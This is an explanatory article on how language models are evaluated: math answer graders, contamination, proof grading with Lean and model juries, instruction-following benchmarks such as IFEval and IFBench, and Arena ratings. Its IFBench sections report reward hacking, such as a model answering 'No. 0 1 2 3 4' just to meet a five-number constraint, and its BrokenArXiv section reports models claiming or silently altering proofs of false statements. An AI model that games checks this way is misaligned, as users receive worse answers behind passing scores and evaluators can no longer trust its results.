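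The simplest equivalence test compares the two strings exactly. It would reject this response because the terms are in a different order. A symbolic test converts both strings into algebraic expressions, usually with SymPy, a free algebra library for Python, and checks whether they have the same value, for example by testing whether their difference simplifies to zero. Hugging Face's Math-Verify extracts the answers itself and compares them symbolically.

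Some models make it difficult to extract the final answer. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026), which describes MathArena's later development, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro almost never boxed its answer, however detailed the instructions were. The team fixed this by sending the model a second message asking it to restate the answer in the right format.

### The same responses under three scorers

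*Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026), a blog post from May, measures how much these steps matter. It samples eight responses per MATH-500 problem from Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model, and scores each of the 4,000 responses in three ways. It then does the same with the larger Qwen3-14B.

| Scorer | Where it looks for the answer | How it compares answers | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B |
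|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | After "Answer:" near the end | Normalized strings | 18.55% | 35.05% |
| B | After "Answer:", then in a box | Normalized strings | 78.15% | 71.73% |
| C | Math-Verify's own search | Symbolic equivalence | 96.35% | 94.53% |

Qwen3-8B's score rose by 59.6 points, from 18.55%, when the grader also accepted boxed answers. The prompt had asked for a last line beginning with "Answer:", but the model had been trained to box its answers, and many responses gave the answer only in a box. Ignoring the requested format should count against the model in a test of instruction following. But the original score greatly understates its mathematical ability, because most of the answers marked wrong were correct.

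The other 18.2 points came from switching to Math-Verify, and the post attributes them to checking for symbolic equivalence. String comparison had rejected 0.5 when the reference answer was 1/2, 2√2 when it was √8, and x² − 2x + 1 when it was (x − 1)².

The split is approximate, because Math-Verify also extracts answers differently, and part of the 18.2 points may come from that. The order matters too, because symbolic algebra can't help when the program hasn't found an answer. The third example also shows a weakness of symbolic tests. If a problem asked the model to factor x² − 2x + 1, a grader that accepted any equivalent expression would give full marks for repeating that expression unchanged.

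Which model ranks higher depends on the scorer. The larger model leads by 16.5 points under scorer A but trails by 6.4 under B and 1.8 under C.

On AIME, where every answer is a whole number, switching from string comparison to Math-Verify added only 2.5 points to the 8B model's score for the 2024 contest and 1.25 for 2025. Taking the answer from the box still added more than 60 points in both years. Whole-number answers therefore remove most of the difficulty of recognizing equivalent answers, but they don't make the answer easier to extract.

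### Re-scoring a leaderboard

Mistakes of this kind distorted the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking, for months. Its mathematics test consisted of the 1,324 hardest problems in MATH, and a response had to end with "Final answer is [answer]. I hope it is correct." Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) reports the results of replacing the old grader and re-scoring all 3,751 models.

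The old grader had made errors in finding, parsing and comparing answers. It found no answer in "So it's 1/9" because the response lacked the required sentence. It could not parse "100%", most matrices or an interval. Even after reading an answer correctly, it treated "k = 1" as different from "1".

On average, a model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 points. Gains varied widely because the old scores partly measured how well a model copied the required sentence, and models that had learned to do this had little to gain. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled, largely because DeepSeek models box their answers. Some models rose 200 places or more in the overall ranking.

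Math-Verify sometimes gives a lower score than a conventional grader. Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026), in *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, scored MATH-500 with both, giving each model 20 attempts per problem. DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 95.2% with the conventional grader and 89.4% with Math-Verify. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen3-14B trailed the base version by 10.8 points with the conventional grader but by only 0.8 points with Math-Verify. A problem counts as solved if the grader wrongly accepts even one of the 20 answers, so a lenient grader inflates scores more than it would with a single attempt.

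### Testing the checkers themselves

All of these comparisons use models' responses, so someone has to decide which responses were correct. *Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, September 2026) avoids that step by rewriting 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their meaning, such as adding a period or turning a fraction into a decimal. Any checker that rejects one of these rewrites has made a false negative.

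| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted | Main causes of failure |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from DeepSeek-Math | 95.2% | Spaces and punctuation, fractions |
| Checker that tries text, then numbers, then algebra | 87.3% | Answers it could not parse |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9% | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain-expression setting | 53.8% | Spaces and punctuation |

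The two settings of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the pairs, so readers need to know which setting was used to reproduce a score. With the default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93% of the failures, and difficult algebra caused few. The checker sometimes accepted an expression but rejected the same expression when a period followed it.

The string normalizer ranked first, even though string comparison did so badly on Qwen3's responses, because more than half of the rewrites that counted for this checker changed only spaces or punctuation, which it handles well. But it rejected 35.1% of the rewritten square roots and 25.4% of the rewrites between fractions and decimals, and differences of these kinds had lowered Qwen3's score so much.

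Xin acknowledges that real models don't produce these rewrites in the same proportions, so the percentages in the table are not estimates of how many points a model would lose. The sets also differ slightly between checkers, because Xin counted only the kinds of answer that each checker claims to handle.

Xin also tested the checkers on wrong answers, made by changing correct whole-number answers by one. Three of the checkers rejected all of them. The other, which compares answers as text, then as numbers, then using algebra, accepted every one it judged when the reference answer was 10,000 or more, and none below that. It allows a difference of up to one part in 10,000, presumably to allow for rounding, so it accepts 10,001 when the correct answer is 10,000. This bug can't affect AIME, where no answer is above 999, but it could affect GSM8K problems about salaries or house prices.

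### Rules reject, models accept

*From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three rule-based checkers on responses from a reasoning model. GPT-4o's verdicts served as the reference, and people checked 1,000 of them. More than 99% of the responses that the checkers passed were correct, but the checkers passed only 86% of correct responses on average, and 78% on one difficult set. They also rejected correct responses more often when grading stronger models, because the hard problems that only strong models solve tend to have complicated answers.

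A rejection from a rule-based checker is thus much less informative than a pass. In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) examined 226,000 responses that a rule-based checker had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. They counted a response as correct only if two language models agreed that it was, and a manual check of 200 responses found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of the rejected responses, so it doesn't show what share of all correct responses the checker rejected. The most common cause of the wrongful rejections was ordinary language in the answer, followed by formatting and notation, such as an interval where the reference answer had an inequality.

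Language models used as checkers accept bad responses more often than rule-based checkers do. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that on MATH-500 a rule-based checker rejected 10.4% of good responses and accepted no bad ones, while a language model rejected 16.2% of good responses and accepted 33.6% of bad ones.

The difference comes from what each kind of checker requires to accept an answer. A rule-based checker must find the answer, parse it and establish that it equals the reference answer. If any step fails, the checker usually rejects the answer, so nearly every gap in the rules produces a false negative. A false positive occurs when a rule is too loose, like the tolerance Xin found or the "last number" rule in the bakery example.

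A language model used as a grader has no such sequence of steps. It reads the text and gives a verdict, so it can mistake a fluent solution that stops just short of the answer for a finished one. Some models even accept responses that contain no mathematics, such as a single colon. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3-70B accepted single symbols and stock opening phrases 80.6% of the time on average, and GPT-4o accepted them 14.6% of the time.

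There are exceptions in both directions. On a test where researchers made the bad responses by corrupting good ones, the model AceMath-7B-RM accepted only 2.0% of the bad responses but rejected 39.2% of the good ones. When a strong model and a strict program disagree, the program is now often wrong.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough*, compared a strict symbolic checker with GPT-5.5 on 997 responses. GPT-5.5 accepted 127 responses that the program rejected, and the reverse happened only once. One of the researchers then reviewed 40 of the 127 without seeing either verdict. Six responses ended before they could be judged. Of the other 34:

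- 18 were correct answers that the program could not parse or match
- 6 had a defective reference answer
- 10 were wrong answers that GPT-5.5 had accepted

After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Wang and colleagues estimate that the program made a grading error on about 8.7% of all responses. Most of the responses in this sample were wrong, so as a share of the good responses, the errors could be as high as a third. The same calculation puts GPT-5.5's wrongly accepted answers at about 4% of all responses. The review was small and a single person did it, so neither figure is precise.

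On AIME, the form of the answer mattered far more than the choice of grader. GPT-5.5 and the program disagreed in this way on 0.7% of AIME responses, compared with 17.9% for NuminaMath problems, whose answers take many forms.

Some of the reference answers from NuminaMath were wrong. For one problem, the stored answer was 4884, but the correct answer was 49894. For another, the stored answer included only one of two solutions. Answer extraction also caused scoring errors. On a two-part problem, Qwen3-8B boxed the correct answer to each part in all eight attempts, but the program read only the last box and gave it zero out of eight.

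MathArena originally graded final answers with a SymPy parser and a language model, and people reviewed every answer on which the two gave different verdicts. The parser needed more and more manual fixes as the problems got harder, so in August 2026 the team replaced it with a language model that compares the final answer with the reference answer. On earlier questions, the new grader's verdict matched the established one 99.65% of the time.

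That is hard to reconcile with a model that accepts a third of bad responses, unless the models or the tasks were very different. Deciding whether two short expressions are equal is easier than judging an entire response, and the best models have improved a lot. A weak model judging whether a long solution is correct may still be far too lenient.

Huang and colleagues combine the two methods, which seems sensible where a study can't run a strong model on every response. They apply the rules first, then use a small model to check only the responses that the rules reject. This recovered about three more of every 100 correct responses, and over 98% of the accepted responses were correct. The combination works less well when the checker supplies the reward in training, because the model being trained can learn to write incorrect responses that the checker accepts.

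### A right answer from wrong reasoning

Even a perfect comparison of final answers doesn't check how the model reached its answer. In the bakery problem, a model could miscalculate 6 times 12 as 75, then subtract 48 instead of 45 and still get 27. It could also guess, or try every possibility without showing why one must be right.

*When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) looked for flawed reasoning behind correct answers from three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. On GSM8K, between 44% and 63% of the correct answers scored below 0.8 on its measure of reasoning quality. That cutoff is a matter of choice. Longer explanations also have more places to lose marks, which may be why the wordier Qwen model did worst. The models are small and fairly old, so these figures shouldn't be applied to the best current ones, but they show that a GSM8K score is a poor guide to whether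 a small model's explanations are sound.

The same gap appears in stronger models on contests that require proofs. In 2025, GPT-5 averaged 91.3% on four contests with final answers. It scored 38% on the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), which requires proofs, even after picking its best proof from 32 attempts at each problem. A grader who looked at some of the unselected proofs estimated that models would have scored under 10% without this selection. The IMO is also a harder contest, so the need for a proof explains only part of the drop.

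### Problems seen in training

Contest answers are easy to memorize. An AIME answer has at most three digits, and past contests are widely available online, often with full solutions.

To look for contamination, Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 contests. Because one year's problems may be harder, they used human results to adjust for difficulty. Without contamination, a model should place at about the same percentile of human contestants in both years. On AIME 2024, many models scored 10 to 20 points higher than expected from their 2025 percentile, and QwQ-Preview-32B, an early reasoning model, scored about 40 points higher.

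The gap was much smaller for HMMT, probably because fewer people discuss and repost its problems. This supports the contamination explanation, because if the models were just worse at new problems, the gap should have been the same on both contests.

New contests can also include problems that were already online. The team found earlier online versions of eight AIME 2025 problems and one HMMT problem. Most were among the easier problems, so the effect on scores was small. For studies of fine-tuned models, the larger risk is that the training set contains the test problems. A gain on AIME 2024 after training on a big collection of contest problems could come from better reasoning or from having seen the answers, so a gain on the newest contest is much more convincing.

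### Proofs graded by people and models

By 2026, even new contests had become too easy for the best models. GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME 2026 and the February 2026 HMMT. MathArena has retired these benchmarks from its main ranking, though Dekoninck and colleagues still recommend them for smaller models and for testing new training methods. Harder final-answer questions may soon become too easy as well. In October, GPT-6.1 Sol already scored 90.4% on ArXivMath, MathArena's monthly set of questions from new research papers.

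Some evaluations grade whole proofs instead. For the 2025 IMO, two experts independently graded each anonymous solution against a scheme that gave points for partial progress. The organizers of the Putnam, a contest for American and Canadian undergraduates, had their official graders mark AI solutions to the December 2025 problems. One system built on a DeepSeek model scored 86%, which would have placed it among the top three human participants.

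Human grading is slow, so the team tried using a jury of three models to grade proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Each judge scored every proof out of seven. If the scores were close, the lowest one counted, because model judges tend to score too high. Otherwise, the judges read one another's assessments and scored the proof again. People then reviewed every proof.

| Grader | Score for GPT-5.4's proofs | Score for Gemini 3.1 Pro's proofs | Score for Claude Opus 4.6's proofs |
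|---|---|---|---|
| People, after reviewing the jury's work | 95.2% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Jury of three models | 95.2% | 73.8% | 46.4% |
| GPT-5.4 alone | 95.8% | 74.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 95.8% | 80.4% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro alone | 95.2% | 85.7% | 66.1% |

The jury's scores were within a point of the human scores, while Gemini, judging alone, gave Claude's proofs 19 points too many. GPT-5.4 was the best single judge. The team had to rewrite most of the model-written marking schemes, and small problems in the wording of the grading instructions caused many of the disagreements between people and the jury.

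The agreement between the jury and the human reviewers is probably a little overstated, because the reviewers could read the jury's explanations, and for two geometry problems with pages of algebra they assumed the jury had found every error. There were also only six problems. Still, the models' improvement is too large to come from grading. The best score on the 2025 USAMO was just under 5%, and GPT-5.5 scored 98% in 2026.

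Research proofs are harder to check. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tested model graders on 21 proofs, 10 of them with a serious flaw. The ordinary graders missed the planted errors and rejected valid proofs over minor points. A more elaborate agent caught all 10 flaws but accepted only 8 of the 11 valid proofs. One of its objections was technically correct, because the proof relied on a convention that experts take for granted but the problem did not state.

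MathArena's BrokenArXiv asks models to prove false statements. Any claimed proof must be wrong, so the judge only has to identify what the model claimed and doesn't have to check a difficult proof. A response earns three points for saying that the statement is false, two for admitting failure or openly changing the statement, one for silently changing it, and none for claiming to prove it. A model that always admitted failure would score 66.7%. In October, Gemini 4 Argon scored 39.8%, even though it answered 83% of that month's ArXivMath questions correctly, so a model can evidently be good at finding answers and still claim proofs it doesn't have.

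### What a Lean check certifies

A proof written in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, can be checked without having to trust a person or model. Lean's kernel, a small program at its core, checks that every step follows from the ones before. In MathArena's ArXivLean, a model receives a theorem from a recent paper, both in English and as a formal Lean statement, and has to write a proof that Lean accepts. A separate tool checks that the model has not changed the meaning of the statement. Claude Opus 5.5 proved 47.2% of the 53 problems in the September edition, and GPT-6.1 Sol proved 35.8%.

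The kernel checks a proof against the formal statement, but it doesn't check whether that statement means the same thing as the English one. Suppose a theorem is about whole numbers greater than 10, and the person or model translating it accidentally also requires them to be less than 5. No such number exists, so any claim about all such numbers is automatically true, and a one-line proof will pass, which inflates scores. If the translation instead leaves out a necessary condition, such as that a number isn't zero, the formal statement may be false. In that case even a model that can prove the original theorem will fail, which lowers scores.

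These problems are common. Gupta and Joshi's survey describes an audit of five Lean benchmarks in which automatic checks produced 4,833 findings, including empty statements, loopholes and statements that no one could prove. Only 398 of the findings came with a mechanical proof, so the number of real faults may be much lower. The survey also covers a system that translates models' ordinary answers into Lean and then tries to prove them. About 15% of the answers it accepted were wrong, despite the formal proof.

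For ArXivLean, a person experienced in Lean compares every formal statement with the claim in the paper. The reviewer also drops theorems whose proofs would be impractical to write in Lean. Without that selection, models would score close to zero, so a score of 47.2% applies only to theorems with proofs that are practical to write in Lean, not to recent mathematics in general.

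## Chat scored by programs that check instructions

A simple program can check whether a blog post about sleep meets a user's request for at least 400 words, but it can't tell which of two such posts is better. Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, built a benchmark called IFEval entirely from requirements that code can check.

IFEval uses 25 kinds of instruction. Some limit the number of words, sentences or paragraphs. Others require or forbid particular words, ask for all capital letters, ban commas or specify the last sentence. IFEval's developers attached one to three random instructions to a simple task, such as writing an essay. A language model then removed illogical combinations, such as five paragraphs in under 20 words, and reworded the rest. The developers edited each prompt by hand, producing a set of 541.

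The program checks only these instructions. For example, one prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of 487 words. The program only counts the words, so a response that names the wrong person can still pass.

### Four scores from the same responses

Zhou and colleagues calculate four scores for each model. The *prompt-level* score is the share of prompts for which the response follows every instruction. The *instruction-level* score is the share of instructions that the model followed across all prompts. Each has a *strict* and a *loose* version.

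Suppose a model answers three prompts with two instructions each, and a strict program checks the responses:

| Task | First instruction | Second instruction | Both followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem about rain | All lowercase: yes | Include "umbrella": yes | Yes |
| Soup recipe | Title in double angle brackets: yes | At least 200 words: no, it has 150 | No |
| Packing list | Exactly three bullet points: yes | No commas: no | No |

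The model followed both instructions in one prompt out of three, so its prompt-level score is 33%. It followed four instructions out of six, so its instruction-level score is 67%.

Most users would be happy with the packing list, but the response fails the check. The list itself has no commas, but the model's opening line, "Sure, here it is:", has one. Bold type causes similar failures. If an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold type keep the text from matching.

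The loose version allows for such details by running each check on eight variants of the response: the original, and those made by removing the asterisks, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. An instruction counts as followed if any variant passes. The packing list passes without its first line, so the loose scores are 67% by prompt and 83% by instruction. The recipe still fails, because removing text can't make it longer.

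The loose check can also accept bad responses. Suppose a prompt asks for a title and at most 100 words, and the response has 104 words, including a six-word title on the first line. The response passes the word limit because it has 98 words without the title, and it passes the title instruction because the original version has one. The program checks each instruction separately, so it accepts the response even though no single version satisfies both instructions. Zhou and colleagues therefore treat the loose score as a complement to the strict one.

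In the first results, GPT-4 scored from 76.9% (strict, by prompt) to 85.4% (loose, by instruction). PaLM 2 S, a smaller Google model, scored from 43.1% to 59.1% on the same measures. For both models, counting by instruction instead of by prompt raised the score more than the loose check did.

Later studies differ in which scores they report. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) gives both strict scores, and *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four. *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning* (2026) gives only the loose instruction-level score, which is usually the highest. Two studies of PaLM 2 S could therefore have published "IFEval" scores 16 points apart for the same responses.

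### New kinds of instruction

By 2025 many leading models scored above 80% on IFEval, including some with only two billion parameters. Developers often train models on the same 25 kinds of instruction that IFEval tests, so a high score could reflect a general ability to follow instructions or practice on those 25 kinds.

*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, a benchmark with 58 new kinds of instruction, called constraints. One requires two statements for every question, and another requires, for example, every third word to be in French. The 300 prompts combine these constraints with unreleased requests from real users, and people checked that each combination made sense. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both scored below 50%.

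Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's instructions. Overfitting probably explains part of the drop in scores on IFBench, but the team also chose difficult constraints for IFBench, so scores would have dropped even without overfitting. Their training experiment is more informative. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model further with RL, using IFEval-style checking programs to compute the reward. The training prompts used IFEval's 25 kinds of instruction and 29 others, but none from IFBench.

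| Tülu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| After training on the checks alone | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| After training on the checks and a general quality score | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

Practice on known constraints helps with new ones, since the IFBench score rose by 19 points. But the model still followed the new constraints far less reliably than the ones it had practised. A model trained on one range of values (such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences) and tested on another (1 to 20) also did consistently worse than a model trained on the range in the test.

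In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wrote nine variants of every IFEval prompt by rephrasing it, adding a harmless extra requirement, or changing a number or the task. GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the original prompts, but it passed both the original and all nine variants for only 78.4% of prompts.

A model with an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 passed all ten 78.4% of the time, so this drop isn't evidence that it had memorized the originals. The 78.4% is more useful as an estimate of how far a user can rely on the model when the wording varies.

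### Passing every check without answering

Training on the checks alone lowered the Tülu model's score by 12 points on AlpacaEval 2, where a judge compares whole responses. The effect was much stronger when Pyatkin and colleagues gave the same kind of training to a Qwen 2.5 base model with no other instruction training. It scored 87.8% on IFEval, but only 15.3% on GSM8K's word problems and 1.1% on AlpacaEval 2.

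In one of their examples, the prompt describes a flower shop and asks how far it should cut its prices to maximize profit. It also requires at least 972 words, five uses of "interview" and four other keywords. A model trained too heavily on such checks filled its response with the keywords, repeated in bold.

Leading models do this too. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) describes a request that also required the response to contain exactly five numbers. DeepSeek V4 Pro replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4" and got full marks. Without the constraint, it gave a proper explanation. Three judges rated the explanation 9.33 out of 10 on average and the short reply 2.00.

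Among the leading models that Yoon and colleagues studied, those with higher IFBench scores tended to give worse answers. All of the models answered well without constraints, but adding constraints reduced answer quality most in the models that followed the most constraints.

Some loss of quality is unavoidable. A tiramisu recipe that never repeats a word won't be a good recipe, and the judges rated each response against the request alone, so they might penalize oddities that the constraint required. But when Yoon and colleagues trained five small model setups on the checks, average quality fell from 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10, while the share of IFBench prompts passed rose from 27.0% to 44.9%. Quality fell by 1.26 points even on prompts that the model had passed both before and after training, and the constraints can't explain that drop because they hadn't changed.

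The same pattern appears in the Olmo 3 models, whose longer RL stage raised IFBench scores and lowered AlpacaEval 2 scores. Yoon and colleagues compared three pairs of checkpoints, and in each pair the one with RL followed more constraints but answered the requests less well than the earlier one.

Both teams tried to prevent this by changing the reward. Pyatkin and colleagues added a score from a model trained on human-style preferences. Yoon and colleagues added a bonus for responses that would have been about as likely from the original model if it had been given only the request. Quality held up much better with both methods, but more than half of the IFBench gain disappeared. A large part of the original gain may therefore have come at the expense of answer quality.

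### Longer conversations and softer instructions

Real users add requirements as a conversation goes on, and a simple program can't check many of them, such as a friendly tone or an explanation suited to a child. Newer benchmarks include requirements added mid-conversation, requirements a simple program can't check, or both.

Multi-IF also uses programs to check whether a model followed instructions, but it tests conversations with several turns. The survey *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025) says it expands IFEval prompts into 4,501 conversations in eight languages. *VerIF* (2025) reports that one model scored 84.5% on IFEval (strict, by prompt) but 54.0% on the third turn of Multi-IF. The extra turns and the other languages may both have contributed to the gap.

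*AdvancedIF* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a judge instead. People wrote all 1,645 conversations and a list of criteria for each final response. Many conversations begin with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions from whoever runs the chatbot. By comparison, MultiChallenge, an earlier benchmark that also uses a judge and tests whether models forget instructions from previous turns, has 273 prompts.

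AdvancedIF gives credit only if the response meets every criterion. GPT-5 averaged 77.9% and Gemini 3 Pro 74.7%. The prompts are deliberately difficult, because the prompt writers kept only those on which a model had failed. GPT-5 scored 86.9% on single requests and 73.9% on instructions carried over from earlier turns, even though the latter had fewer criteria on average.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexIF*, tested more directly whether models forget what users told them earlier, and found that they do not. In one half of the benchmark, one to three IFBench constraints are spread over a conversation of four to ten user turns, and programs check only the final response. They kept a task only if a strong model satisfied every constraint in at least one of eight attempts.

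The 14 models in the study followed constraints from the first turn as often as those from the last, and longer conversations made no measurable difference. The number of constraints mattered much more. On average, models passed 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Their success rate on individual constraints hardly changed, but each added constraint was another chance to fail, as in the example with the poem, the recipe and the packing list. Forgetting may still matter in longer conversations, since accuracy on another benchmark fell over 50 turns. In AdvancedIF, the carried-over instructions also include details scattered through the chat and repeated edits to a text, which may be harder for reasons other than memory.

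The other half of ComplexIF uses softer requirements, such as keeping up a tour guide persona, and a judge checks most of them. Models met 90.6% of these requirements, compared with 37.5% of the program-checked constraints. But the average task has almost seven requirements, so the models passed only 53.0% to 76.5% of the tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came first in this half, but this is weak evidence that it is the best model at such tasks, because it also wrote them, had to be able to pass them during construction, and served as one of the three judges.

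### Scores in late 2026

IFEval no longer separates the leading models. The five best commercial models in Dong and colleagues' 2025 test scored between 93.3% and 95.9%, a difference of about 14 prompts. By June 2026, the leaderboard site LLM Stats listed Qwen3.5-27B, an open model with 27 billion parameters, at 95.0%. Good models may be unable to earn some of the last few points on the original version, because Dong and colleagues found flawed or ambiguous prompts in it that they had to correct.

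Ai2 (2026), the institute that created IFBench, wrote in a blog post of May 11 that the benchmark had not saturated. Five weeks later, Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, removed it from its main index "due to saturation". Yet the May scores were far apart. Grok 4.20 scored 82.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 75.9%, while three Claude models scored between 54.3% and 58.6%, including Claude Opus 4.7, which ranked near the top of the company's index.

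IFBench scores can therefore still differ widely between strong models, but the differences are weak evidence of which model is better overall. One possible reason, suggested by Yoon and colleagues' results, is that some models get high scores by making their answers worse to satisfy the constraint.

Artificial Analysis still runs IFBench on new models. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* specifies 294 single-turn questions, five attempts at each, and loose scoring by prompt. In late November, its *IFBench Benchmark* listed Grok 4.3 first with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each, a difference of about one question. All three models were out by mid-June, so the releases of the following five months had not raised the top score. ComplexIF leaves more room for improvement. The best model tested, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passed only 48.4% of the program-checked tasks, though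 Xu and colleagues did not test the newest models.

IFEval is still useful for smaller models. The lowest score in Dong and colleagues' test was 58.0%, from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters. IFEval can also reveal differences that other benchmarks don't. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* found that training on a small, carefully selected set of examples improved scores for knowledge and answer quality, but models trained on the full set followed IFEval's instructions better.

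## Open-ended chat scored by judges and votes

An instruction checker can verify that a packing list has exactly three bullet points, but not whether the list would be useful on a trip. To judge usefulness, evaluators rely on people's votes or on a judge, which for chat is usually a general-purpose language model with a prompt that explains how to assess responses.

A judge can grade one response, usually from 1 to 10, or read two responses to the same request and choose the better one. When judges choose between responses, a model's score is its *win rate*, the share of comparisons it wins, and a tie usually counts as half a win. Grades are convenient because evaluators can score a new model without comparing it with another. But two good responses may both get an 8, even if most readers would prefer one of them. A direct comparison is better at separating them, but a model's win rate depends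 on which model it is compared with.

### Four benchmarks with a judge

Most of the standard chat benchmarks date from 2023 and 2024. Those that use comparisons need a *baseline model*, whose fixed responses are compared with those of each model being tested.

| Benchmark | Requests | What the judge does | Baseline | Treatment of length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (2023) | 80 questions, each with a follow-up | Grades each response from 1 to 10 | None | None |
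| AlpacaEval 2 (2024) | 805 single requests | Chooses between two responses | GPT-4 Turbo | Estimates the win rate at equal length |
| Arena-Hard (2024) | 500 difficult requests from a public voting site | Compares each pair in both orders, on a five-step scale | An early GPT-4 | Optional correction for style |
| WildBench (2024) | 1,024 requests from real chat logs | Grades and compares, using a checklist for each request | Three models | A slight win by a much longer response counts as a tie |

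MT-Bench and AlpacaEval 2 are now mostly of historical interest, though *DACE* still used AlpacaEval 2 in 2026. Arena-Hard v2, from 2025, has 500 newer requests and another 250 for creative writing. Some teams choose their own comparison model, as JetBrains did for Mellum2.

Studies also change the judge. *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Renduchintala et al., 2025) used Llama-3.3-70B to judge MT-Bench, whose original judge was GPT-4. For AlpacaEval, it used GPT-4o-mini as the judge and kept the first version's baseline, OpenAI's 2022 model text-davinci-003.

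### From votes to ratings

The voting site that supplied Arena-Hard's requests opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena, as is the company that runs it. A visitor types a request, reads two responses without knowing which models wrote them, and votes for one or for a tie. Arena reports more than 82 million votes in total.

A plain average of each model's wins would favor models that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every model a rating R and calculates the probability that A beats B from the difference between their ratings:

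**P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))**

If A is 100 points ahead, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/(1 + 0.56) is about 0.64, so A should win about 64% of the votes. A lead of 10 points gives 51%, 200 points gives 76%, and 400 points gives 91%. Adding 500 points to every rating would change none of these predictions, so a rating of 1,400 is meaningful only relative to other models' ratings.

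*Does style matter?* (2024), a post by LMSYS, the research group that started the site, describes the logistic regression that produces the ratings. Each vote is a row of data with a 1 for the model on the left, a −1 for the model on the right, and the outcome. The regression finds the ratings that make the recorded votes most probable.

Suppose A beats B in 64 of 100 votes, and B beats C in 64 of 100. Each gap is about 100 points, so A is about 200 points ahead of C and should win 76% of their comparisons, even if no one has compared them directly. That prediction could easily be wrong if voters like C for some quality that only A lacks. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) lists the assumptions behind the prediction: preferences must be consistent across pairs of models, the votes must be a representative sample, and a chain of comparisons must connect every model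 to every other.

Small gaps between models' scores may be due to chance. According to Arena's current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a model needs at least 1,000 votes to enter the leaderboard, and most get more. With 1,000 votes against equally strong opponents, the 95% margin of error is about 22 points either way. Arena therefore publishes a *rank spread* for each model, the range from the best to the worst rank that the margins of error allow.

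### Why 50% has no fixed meaning

By the same formula, a model rated 1,100 should win 64% of comparisons with a baseline rated 1,000, but only 36% with one rated 1,200. Because the baselines differ, Chatterjee and colleagues' win rates against text-davinci-003 can't be compared with Tülu 3's win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, although both used the same 805 AlpacaEval requests.

An outdated baseline also makes progress look smaller. A gain of 100 rating points raises the win rate from 50% to 64% for a model level with the baseline, but only from 91% to 95% for a model already 400 points ahead.

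Changing the judge can matter as much. When model judges graded proofs from the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored Claude Opus 4.6's proofs 19 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4 did.

The choice of prompts matters because a model may have been trained on similar ones. Singh and colleagues fine-tuned a model several times with the same amount of data, but varied the share that came from the Arena. The model won 23.5% of its Arena-Hard comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B when none of the data came from the Arena, and 49.9% when 70% did, while its results on other tasks improved little. The second result therefore shows only that the two models were about equally good on this kind of prompt, according to this judge.

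### Paying for length and cheerfulness

LMSYS began to study style in 2024 because GPT-4o-mini ranked surprisingly high and Claude surprisingly low. The team added four features to the regression, which measure how the two responses differ in length and in the number of headers, lists and bold phrases. The regression then attributes part of each win to style and the rest to the model.

LMSYS divides each difference by the sum of the two values, so a 20-token gap is small between responses of 500 and 520 tokens (20/1,020, or 0.02) but large between responses of 20 and 40 tokens (20/60, or 0.33).

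Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold type. Every feature was scaled to a standard deviation of one, so a length advantage of one standard deviation would win about 56% of votes between equally strong models, the same effect as a lead of 43 rating points. After the correction, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

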